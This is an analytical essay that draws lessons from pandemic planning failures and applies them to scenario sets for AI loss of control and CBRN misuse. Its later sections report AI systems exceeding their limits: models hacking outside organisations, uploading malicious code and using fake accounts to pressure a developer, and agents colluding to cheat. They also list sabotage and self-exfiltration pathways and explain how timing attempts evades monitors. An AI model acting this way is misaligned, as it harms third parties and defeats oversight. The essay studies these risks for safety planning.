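The figure of 200 deaths came from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. In 2013 an expert committee told the Department of Health that a new respiratory disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The department used SARS as its only model anyway, which Hallett calls a significant error because it implied to everyone further down the system that outbreaks of such diseases stay small. In a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people.

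The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about control. In the 2019 assessment, basic contact tracing stopped the emerging disease, which is partly why the numbers were so low. The influenza scenario left out all response measures, on the grounds that their effects were hard to predict. Nobody assessed a disease that basic tracing could not stop but a far larger tracing system could slow. An AI company would leave the same gap if it modelled only small incidents that its monitoring catches and a takeover that nothing can stop, without a scenario whose outcome depends on how good the safeguards are.

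### Planning to cope

The influenza scenario was the foundation of Britain's only pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated before Covid-19. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that gives:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy told local planners to prepare to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It said the country almost certainly could not contain a new virus and could not rely on local measures even to buy time. It never mentioned suppression, which means cutting transmission enough that the epidemic shrinks.

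The influenza plans didn't include tracing and isolation on a huge scale, which was more reasonable for influenza than it looks now. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate a patient's contacts. The first strains of Covid-19 took closer to five. The influenza scenario had more deaths than Covid-19, but it was a poor bounding scenario, like the largest pipe break for American reactors, because a less deadly but slower virus required measures that the plans left out.

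Britain consequently planned much more for managing deaths than for testing. Public Health England, the national public health agency at the time, expected to deal with a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection, which it regarded as "large scale". Four special treatment centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds in total.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He has an obvious interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, although he had been in charge of it since July 2018. But his argument is persuasive, because a government that had planned to suppress influenza would have had much of what it needed against a coronavirus. If it had instead planned for a coronavirus but aimed only to cope with it, it would still have lacked a testing system.

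### Five faults and a foreseeable virus

Hallett found five major faults in the way the government assessed risk:

1. It relied on one pandemic scenario, influenza, and on how likely that scenario was.
2. It planned for the effects of a disease and neglected ways to prevent its spread.
3. It paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, can set off others.
4. It overlooked long-term risks, such as poor health and poverty, that make some people more vulnerable.
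5. It did not connect its assessments to what the country could actually do, such as testing people on a large scale.

The third fault partly follows from the second, because officials who never considered a lockdown had no reason to estimate what one would cost. George Osborne, the finance minister from 2010 to 2016, said that the Treasury had not planned for people staying at home for months, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly explained a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the country's risk assessments still had no full analysis of such measures.

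Hallett found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, because SARS had appeared in 2002 and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, had caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. She rejected several departments' description of Covid-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Her conclusion seems right in the sense that somebody could have written the scenario down, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have predicted the year or the death toll.

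### The case for a single worst case

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments. She told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, and that her unit lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. She said the scenarios were used to identify capabilities that the government could adapt quickly when something else happened. Officials described the worst case as "a scenario, not a prediction".

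Planners do need a number, because a hospital cannot decide how many ventilators to buy for "a range of possible pandemics". A common worst case also lets hospitals, councils and prisons prepare for the same emergency. The choice of influenza was well supported, since experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that planners had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan in case attempts to stop one failed.

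The argument about capacity is weaker, because filling the gap required only one more scenario, not dozens. A scenario with a coronavirus that spread between people as easily as influenza would have been enough to make planners consider mass testing. Hammond's argument about adaptable capabilities fails because a country can adapt a testing system to a new virus only if it already has one, and the influenza scenario had never given anyone a reason to build a large one.

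People can treat a scenario as a forecast even when it is labelled a scenario. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 British deaths, but fewer than 500 occurred. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, was uneasy that people could mistake such a figure for a prediction. In early 2020, the reasonable worst case for Covid caused a different problem. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, thought ministers acted slowly because they concentrated on how likely the worst case was and too little on what would probably happen.

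### Alice and Cygnus

In 2016, the British government rehearsed both a coronavirus outbreak and an influenza pandemic. In February, Exercise Alice brought health officials together in London to discuss a hypothetical outbreak of MERS in England. The outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed isolating people in hotels and asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people.

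Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a test for the virus with a plan for expanding capacity, writing a briefing on South Korea's experience, and comparing the costs and benefits of enforced quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anybody. It partly completed some, but nobody wrote the briefing or planned for quarantine. The association representing local councils, whose members would have had to support people in isolation, first heard of Alice in autumn 2022.

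More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, including ministers, civil servants, hospital managers and the staff of six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week, with a vaccine on order but not yet available and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths expected. Because the exercise started in week seven, participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

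The exercise showed that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some participants had no written plan and relied on what colleagues remembered from 2009. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes could take them. Public Health England set out 22 detailed lessons and four broad ones:

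- write a single overview of who does what in a pandemic
- prepare emergency legislation
- find out how the public would react
- make it possible to expand services quickly

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and asked officials to study more radical ways of controlling transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the work, but its plan left out that request and another for scenarios covering different kinds of pandemic. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

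Brexit is only part of the explanation, because the board was already running late. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said the Brexit preparations had also left the government with about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Cygnus led officials to draft an influenza bill that became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although its powers proved insufficient.

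Alice covered containment for only 50 cases, and Cygnus covered a national emergency after containment had failed, so neither covered the containment of a larger outbreak. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

South Korea learned more from the same virus. After its MERS outbreak, it added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used both in January 2020. However, South Korea was also preparing for a repeat of its last outbreak, and the next pandemic happened to be another coronavirus. If it had been a fast-moving influenza, British planners might have looked far-sighted.

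### What has changed since

Hallett recommended replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also recommended that each assessment cover prevention, how emergencies combine, the effect on vulnerable people and the country's real capabilities. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already told the government in 2021 to write several scenarios for each risk and to rely less on likelihood when setting priorities.

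The UK government agreed that its planning should not rest on one scenario alone. Its 2022 risk assessment had already included more general pandemic scenarios, and in January 2025 it reported that it had brought more outside challenge into the process. The July 2025 update to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) lists the recommendation on committee structures as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

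In March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care replaced the 2011 strategy with its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which commits the government to preparing for diseases that spread by any of five routes: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The government also promises tests that can reach the whole population if necessary and, by March 2027, a draft law covering every type of pandemic.

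But the strategy still uses a reasonable worst case of 840,000 deaths from an unmitigated respiratory pandemic, almost the same figure as in 2011. The similarity matters less now because the accompanying plans include ways to stop transmission. Planning for the other four transmission routes is much less developed. By March the government had published a review of which protective measures work against respiratory diseases and had promised reviews for the other routes.

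There has been less progress on combined emergencies. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called current resilience plans largely out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time rather than several that happen together or cause one another. This is close to the third fault Hallett identified two years earlier.

### Pegasus

The government tested its new approach in Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people from every part of the UK. According to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The exercise covered the emergence of the virus on 18 September 2025, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October.

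Pegasus avoided two weaknesses of Cygnus. It started at the beginning of the outbreak, and the first objective in NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* was to practise deciding how to contain, control or mitigate a pandemic. The organisers also chose an unfamiliar disease so that participants could not simply repeat what they had done in 2020. Beforehand, 17 local emergency planning groups worked through a smaller exercise called Solaris. The groups complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that the organisers would use the groups' feedback to help design the main scenario.

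Only early findings are public. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that people needed a clearer idea of who makes which decisions, especially at local level, and that departments needed to agree which workers should get protective equipment first. Preparatory work on emergency powers was valuable.

The finding about decisions resembles one from Cygnus, which led to a recommendation for a single document describing each organisation's role. The Cabinet Office produced a new central document of this kind in 2025, nine years after Cygnus, but Pegasus then showed that roles were still unclear.

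The full report is due in winter 2026, after a final phase on recovery that ministers planned for the summer. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks for a report within three months of the end of an exercise. The government can argue that the three months begin only after the recovery phase, but local planners will have waited more than a year for detailed lessons from the first three days.

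### Dark Winter and a rate of ten

American officials had a different problem with an exercise in June 2001. In Dark Winter, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack on shoppers in three states. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies designed it with three other organisations. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Starting with 3,000 cases, and without more vaccine or effective controls, the outbreak would grow like this:

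3,000 → 30,000 → 300,000 → 3,000,000

About a third of those infected would die. The designers took the rate from the post-war European outbreaks that most resembled their scenario, many of which occurred in winter and in hospitals. They could also point out that Americans had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so fewer people were immune than in the past.

Other researchers thought the rate was far too high. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2001 that in most past outbreaks, each person with smallpox had infected fewer than two others on average, and they used three in their own model. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* that year, estimated between 3.5 and 6 for a modern population. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg later criticised the exercise for exaggerating how fast the disease would spread. With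 a rate of three, the 3,000 cases would have grown to 81,000 over the same three steps instead of 3 million.

The rate also affects which policy looks sensible. If each patient infects R others, an outbreak shrinks only if controls prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1 ÷ R

To stop an outbreak from growing, health workers must prevent 67% of infections if each patient would otherwise infect three people on average (an R of three), and 90% if R is ten. They might prevent 67% by finding patients and vaccinating the people around them, which is how they eradicated smallpox. Preventing 90% would be much harder, so a high R makes vaccinating the whole population seem necessary.

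After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, the US government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers and then millions of emergency workers. Only about 40,000 civilians received the vaccine before the programme wound down in 2003, partly because of worries about side effects.

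Dark Winter probably had some influence. Its organisers briefed senior officials, reportedly including Vice President Dick Cheney, and the exercise made the shortage of vaccine vivid. But the anthrax letters and the approaching war with Iraq would have alarmed the government anyway. Stockpiling vaccine also made sense at either rate of transmission, because the doses could be stored until needed. The case for vaccinating healthy people before any attack depended much more on the assumed rate, because they faced the side effects immediately.

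### Crimson Contagion

Federal agencies and 12 states took part in the US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019. Its scenario closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic that followed. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American case was in Chicago. The virus made 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000.

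Participants in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise could not agree which federal agency was in charge. States didn't know how to request equipment, American factories could not make enough masks and ventilators, and officials gave conflicting advice about closing schools. A draft report described these problems in October 2019. *The New York Times* revealed the report in March 2020, when all of the problems were recurring during the COVID-19 pandemic.

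The organisers chose influenza, as in Cygnus, but most of their warnings applied to any respiratory pandemic. They had only a few months to act on these warnings, so it would be unfair to blame the lack of masks on inaction after this exercise alone. But American officials had known about many of the same shortages for years.

### Which failure was most common

These cases involve three kinds of failure. Planners can choose the wrong scenario, use a wrong number in the right one, or ignore the warnings from a scenario that was correct on the important points.

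| Case | Main failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| British influenza strategy | Wrong scenario | One disease stood in for all pandemics |
| British emerging disease scenario | Wrong number | A new coronavirus, but with only 200 deaths |
| Dark Winter | Wrong number | A transmission rate of ten, probably two or three times too high |
| Alice | Ignored | Nobody took charge of the actions on testing and quarantine |
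| Cygnus | Ignored | Most lessons were incomplete more than three years later |
| Crimson Contagion | Ignored | Known shortages and confusion recurred within months |

Ignored warnings are the most common failure in these cases, and all three came from exercises that had identified real weaknesses. The count is small and depends on judgement. Hallett treats the British case mainly as a failure to plan for the right scenario, but the government did have a coronavirus outbreak on its list and greatly underestimated its size. Ignored exercises are also easier to find than scenarios nobody thought of, because they leave a record of unfinished actions.

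Hindsight exaggerates all three failures, because readers now know which warnings to look for and nobody has counted the exercises whose recommendations officials ignored without harm. The Cabinet Office set aside other work to deal with an emergency at least 32 times between 2009 and 2023, and some of those decisions were surely right.

The fairest evidence therefore comes from before the pandemic, from people who didn't know that Covid-19 was coming. In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the national risk assessment unevenly in decisions about prevention. In 2016 participants in Exercise Alice asked for a plan to expand testing. In July 2019 Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the assessment didn't properly capture how risks affect one another.

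The failures also reinforced one another. Officials who believed that a new coronavirus would kill 200 people had little reason to plan quickly for mass quarantine. A higher estimate might not have made the actions from Alice seem urgent. Cygnus assumed up to 400,000 deaths from the government's top-ranked risk, and officials still did not finish acting on most of its lessons.

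## Building a scenario set for AI loss of control and CBRN misuse

Pandemic planners can draw on past outbreaks when they choose scenarios, but people assessing catastrophic AI risk have to start mostly from hypothetical scenarios written by others, few of which are detailed enough to model. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and rarely follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Most public estimates are of AI capabilities, which are only one input to a risk model.

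### From 130 works to twelve scenarios

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments for scenarios of loss of control. They kept a scenario if it explained the causal steps, fitted at least one of four published definitions, and was concrete enough for them to put a dollar figure on the outcome. Forty scenarios met the first two conditions, and 12 of those also met the third.

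Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two involve failures of critical infrastructure. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues then defined three degrees of severity:

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop | 0 |
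| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | 4 |

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a 2011 US assessment of national risks. They place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

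Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover events below the line. That is a reasonable way to define the term, but it may only reflect what people choose to write about, since they are less likely to write a paper about a $10 million mishap. Their graph also has less information than it seems to, because they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

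Requiring a dollar figure favours some scenarios over others. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is easy to price while a slow loss of human influence is not, and they left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. They also grouped scenarios by outcome, because most involved several mechanisms that they couldn't separate. An assessor can use the 12 scenarios to check that a set covers the right range of damage, but not that it includes every disputed mechanism.

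Their account of causes is more useful for that. They name two possible triggers, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which could happen even if developers solved alignment. An assessor can include both in the set.

### What developers have modelled

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

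Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks start from fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Their plans for loss of control mostly describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by Campos, a co-author, so a low score partly shows how far a company is from that proposal. But these limitations give little reason to dismiss the result on unknown risks, because a company with no process for finding new risks has little basis for estimating its residual.

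Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an unusually explicit scenario set for misalignment. It lists eight pathways by which an AI system inside an organisation could contribute to a catastrophe:

- doing poor work on safety research without saying so
- deliberately sabotaging particular safety research
- planting flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- corrupting the training data of future models
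- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and acts through these eight pathways, misalignment that arises naturally and acts in some other way, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The second part is a residual category, which most assessments leave out. Anthropic rates it as low under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", essentially because its staff looked for other pathways and found none better than these eight. Car mechanics have overlooked missing branches of a fault tree, so this search doesn't establish that the residual risk is low.

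Much of the argument also depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight undetected. If the claim is true, a clean record is good evidence that a model has not attempted sabotage. If a model attempts sabotage ten times and monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, the monitors would miss all ten only 3% of the time. But if the model can wait for moments when the chance of detection is 2%, the monitors would miss all ten 82% of the time.

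METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

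This review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without the company's permission. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

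### A test that reached the real world

Comparing scenarios with recent incidents is one way to check whether the scenario writers imagined the right things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

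Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

None of Anthropic's eight pathways starts with a test that reaches the real world by accident. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios all have human attackers. The 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues found include one cybersecurity incident, but it causes damage in the billions. Comparing these catastrophe scenarios with the four incidents is a little unfair, because none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

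General methods did better than fully written scenarios. Stix and colleagues advise anyone deploying an AI system to consider every action its access makes possible. Following that advice could have led someone to ask what could happen if a hacking test had a live connection. Wisakanto and colleagues' method of imagining one aspect of a system at its highest plausible level could have prompted the same question.

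People still disagree about the mechanism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The break-ins required both the misconfiguration and the reckless behaviour, so fixing either one would have prevented them.

Another incident shows that the misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious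 Code* (2026) says the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

An incident at OpenAI looked much more like the familiar stories. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and in July began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called METR's account of the incident "exactly what has been predicted", and thought readers would have dismissed the same events as too neat if someone had posted them as fiction.

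If Mowshowitz is right about those readers, a panel screening scenarios for plausibility might have removed one that later happened. But these writers had warned about such events for years, so they have a reason to notice the predictions that came true, and nobody has counted the ones that didn't.

The four Claude incidents also show how easily an organisation can undercount its failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

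### Misuse has a baseline

CBRN misuse is easier to model than loss of control because people have attempted such attacks without AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares risks on seven dimensions. It classifies CBRN misuse as intentional, started by humans and linear, meaning that one step leads to the next without complicated feedback. It treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

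Chin oddly rates the reach of CBRN misuse as "internalized", meaning that most of the harm stays with those directly involved, but a pathogen mainly kills people who had nothing to do with the attack. The linear rating also fits the attack better than its aftermath, since lockdowns and overloaded hospitals can cause further emergencies.

A baseline lets an assessor estimate the effect of AI as a difference. If n is the expected number of attempts a year and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then:

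extra attacks per year = (n × p with AI) − (n × p without AI)

Suppose there would be 0.2 attempts a year without AI, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and 0.3 attempts with AI, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.003 a year.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain levels of biological skill, and again with safeguards in place. The experts expected such skill to raise the risk severalfold and strong safeguards to remove most of the increase.

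Researchers can also measure part of the difference directly. In an uplift trial, they give some participants access to an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless stand-in tasks. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results" in such trials, and that it had also blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending the company's safety record, and his statement includes no numbers, but it is still a good reason to include misuse in a scenario set.

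Nobody can run such a trial for loss of control, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. Jackson and colleagues point out that even the standard tools for modelling cyberattacks assume human attackers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

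### A worked set for loss of control

All numbers in the two worked sets below are invented. An event counts as a catastrophe if it happens from 2027 to 2031 and kills at least a million people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The sets classify each catastrophe by who or what started it, so a pandemic counts as loss of control if an AI system started it on its own and as misuse if a person did. This prevents the same event from being counted in two rows, so the assessor can add the probabilities if they ignore the small chance of two catastrophes in five years.

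Each camp gives each mechanism a weight, which is the chance that it will operate on a large scale. All camps use the same estimates of how likely a catastrophe is if a mechanism does operate at that scale. In reality, people who believe in a mechanism often also think it is more dangerous, but using the same estimates makes the effect of their disagreement about mechanisms easier to see.

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe if the mechanism operates | Concerned camp: weight and risk | Sceptical camp: weight and risk |
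|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with goals of its own evades monitoring and shapes its successor | 20% | 50%, 10.0% | 1%, 0.2% |
| An agent pursues an assigned task into real systems that it should not touch | 2% | 80%, 1.6% | 50%, 1.0% |
| Agents run essential services, and errors spread before staff can take over | 2% | 50%, 1.0% | 80%, 1.6% |
| Residual | – | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Total | – | 15.6% | 3.3% |

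The power-seeking scenario represents the view of Lifland and colleagues, and the essential services scenario represents that of Kapoor and colleagues. The assigned-task scenario might start with a wrong network setting, as the Claude incidents did, and become a catastrophe only if the damage spread through software that many organisations share.

The bounding case tests the safeguards against a power-seeking system that has escaped and that nobody can shut down. It has no row of its own because it is the extreme end of the power-seeking scenario, and a separate row would count it twice.

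Suppose a government can pay for one of three safeguards. The middle columns show how much of each scenario's risk it would remove, and the last two show the reduction in the total, in percentage points:

| Safeguard | Power-seeking | Assigned task | Essential services | Residual | Reduction, concerned | Reduction, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents inside AI companies | 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
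| Strict limits on what agents can reach | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Backup systems for essential services | 5% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The two camps rank the options in opposite order, with monitoring the best choice for the concerned camp and the worst for the sceptical camp. Backup systems get some credit against the residual because a hospital that can work without computers is better prepared for failures nobody has thought of.

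The weight at which the choice changes is much lower than 50%. If w is the weight on power-seeking and the sceptical camp's other figures stay the same, the reductions in percentage points are:

monitoring: 10w + 0.30

backup systems: w + 1.36

The two options are equal when w, the weight on power-seeking, is 0.118, so monitoring is better above about 12%. With the concerned camp's other figures, the threshold is about 13%. The camps therefore only need to agree on whether the weight is above about 13%.

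Monitoring is also the best choice under minimax regret. At worst, it achieves a reduction about one percentage point smaller than the best option would, compared with 2.3 points for limits on access and 3.3 for backup systems.

In the bounding case, monitoring and limits on access have to work before the system escapes, and backup generators would not stop it afterwards. The totals don't show this gap, so the government needs to consider a safeguard missing from the table, such as an agreed way to shut down data centres. Stix and colleagues likewise recommend wide-reaching emergency plans that governments can easily put into effect.

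### A worked set for CBRN misuse

The main dispute here is over what stops would-be attackers. One camp thinks that many of them mostly lack knowledge and help with solving problems, which AI can supply. The other thinks that practical skill, materials and organisation matter more, so AI advice changes little. The table shows how much each camp thinks AI adds to the five-year chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points, on top of a baseline of 0.5% without AI:

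| Actor | Main barrier | Likely scale | Knowledge camp | Practical camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | Knowledge | Usually small | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Small trained group | Practical problem-solving | Regional or larger | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Small trained group, while an AI model's safeguards are not working | The safeguards themselves | Regional or larger | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Well-funded expert programme | Scientific novelty | Global | 0.20 | 0.15 |
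| Residual | – | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Total added by AI | – | – | 2.20 | 0.50 |

Safeguards can fail without a skilled attacker, though scenario writers would probably prefer to describe an attacker who outwits the filter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. When Anthropic eventually discovered the gap, it raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only within the "low" range.

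The expert programme is the bounding case because it could cause the most deaths. An assessor should use it to test hospitals and vaccine production but not the filters on AI models, which matter much more against less capable attackers. British planners made the mistake of using their deadliest scenario to represent diseases that required different measures.

Suppose the choice is between three safeguards. Filters and user checks on AI models would remove 80% of the risk from untrained individuals and half of the risk from small groups when the filters are working. Checks by suppliers of sensitive materials would remove half of the risk from individuals and groups, whether or not the filters are working. Early detection and medical response would remove 40% of the risk in every row, including the residual.

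| Safeguard | Reduction, knowledge camp | Reduction, practical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and user checks | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Supplier checks | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Detection and response | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The camps' totals differ by more than a factor of four, but the camps rank the safeguards in the same order. They could agree to pay for detection and response first without settling their dispute, and these safeguards would also help against natural pandemics and attacks that don't involve AI.

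This agreement depends, however, on how well detection and response work. If they removed only 30% of the risk, the knowledge camp would prefer supplier checks, by 0.75 to 0.66, while the practical camp would still put detection and response first. An assessor should therefore spend some of the research budget on studying how well the safeguards work, rather than all of it on which camp is right about attackers.

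### Reasons for leaving scenarios out

Several plausible scenarios appear in neither table. Some of them still contribute to the residual, and others fall outside the definition of harm or belong in a separate assessment:

| Scenario left out | Reason | In the residual? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most of the harm would come after 2031, so it needs a set covering a longer period | No |
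| People use AI to seize permanent political power | The AI obeys its users, and no CBRN weapon is involved | No |
| An agent deletes a company's database | The damage is far below the threshold, though such cases can help set the weights | No |
| Somebody deliberately trains a model to be misaligned | Too little evidence for a separate estimate | Yes, loss of control |
| Chemical or radiological attack | Very unlikely to kill a million people, so it needs a set with a lower threshold | Yes, misuse |
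| Nuclear attack by a non-state group | AI advice does little about the main barrier, which is getting the material | Yes, misuse |

A reader who thinks gradual loss of influence is the main danger will find these totals far too low, and the table shows why.

### Observations that would move a weight

An agent that secretly kept gaining access after its operators cancelled its task would be useful evidence of power-seeking, because an agent that was only trying too hard to finish the task would have no reason to continue.

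Suppose both camps agree beforehand that a year of testing would reveal this behaviour 60% of the time if power-seeking is real and, because of errors or odd test designs, 4% of the time if it isn't. If testers see the behaviour, the weight the sceptical camp gives to power-seeking rises from 1% to 13%, about where monitoring becomes the best safeguard, and the concerned camp's rises from 50% to 94%. If testers don't see it, the concerned camp's weight falls to 29%, still well above the switching point, so a single year without a sighting would not change that camp's choice.

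A clean year is even weaker evidence if models can tell when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation. If recognising the evaluation cut the chance of revealing real power-seeking from 60% to 20%, a clean year would lower the concerned camp's weight only to 45%.

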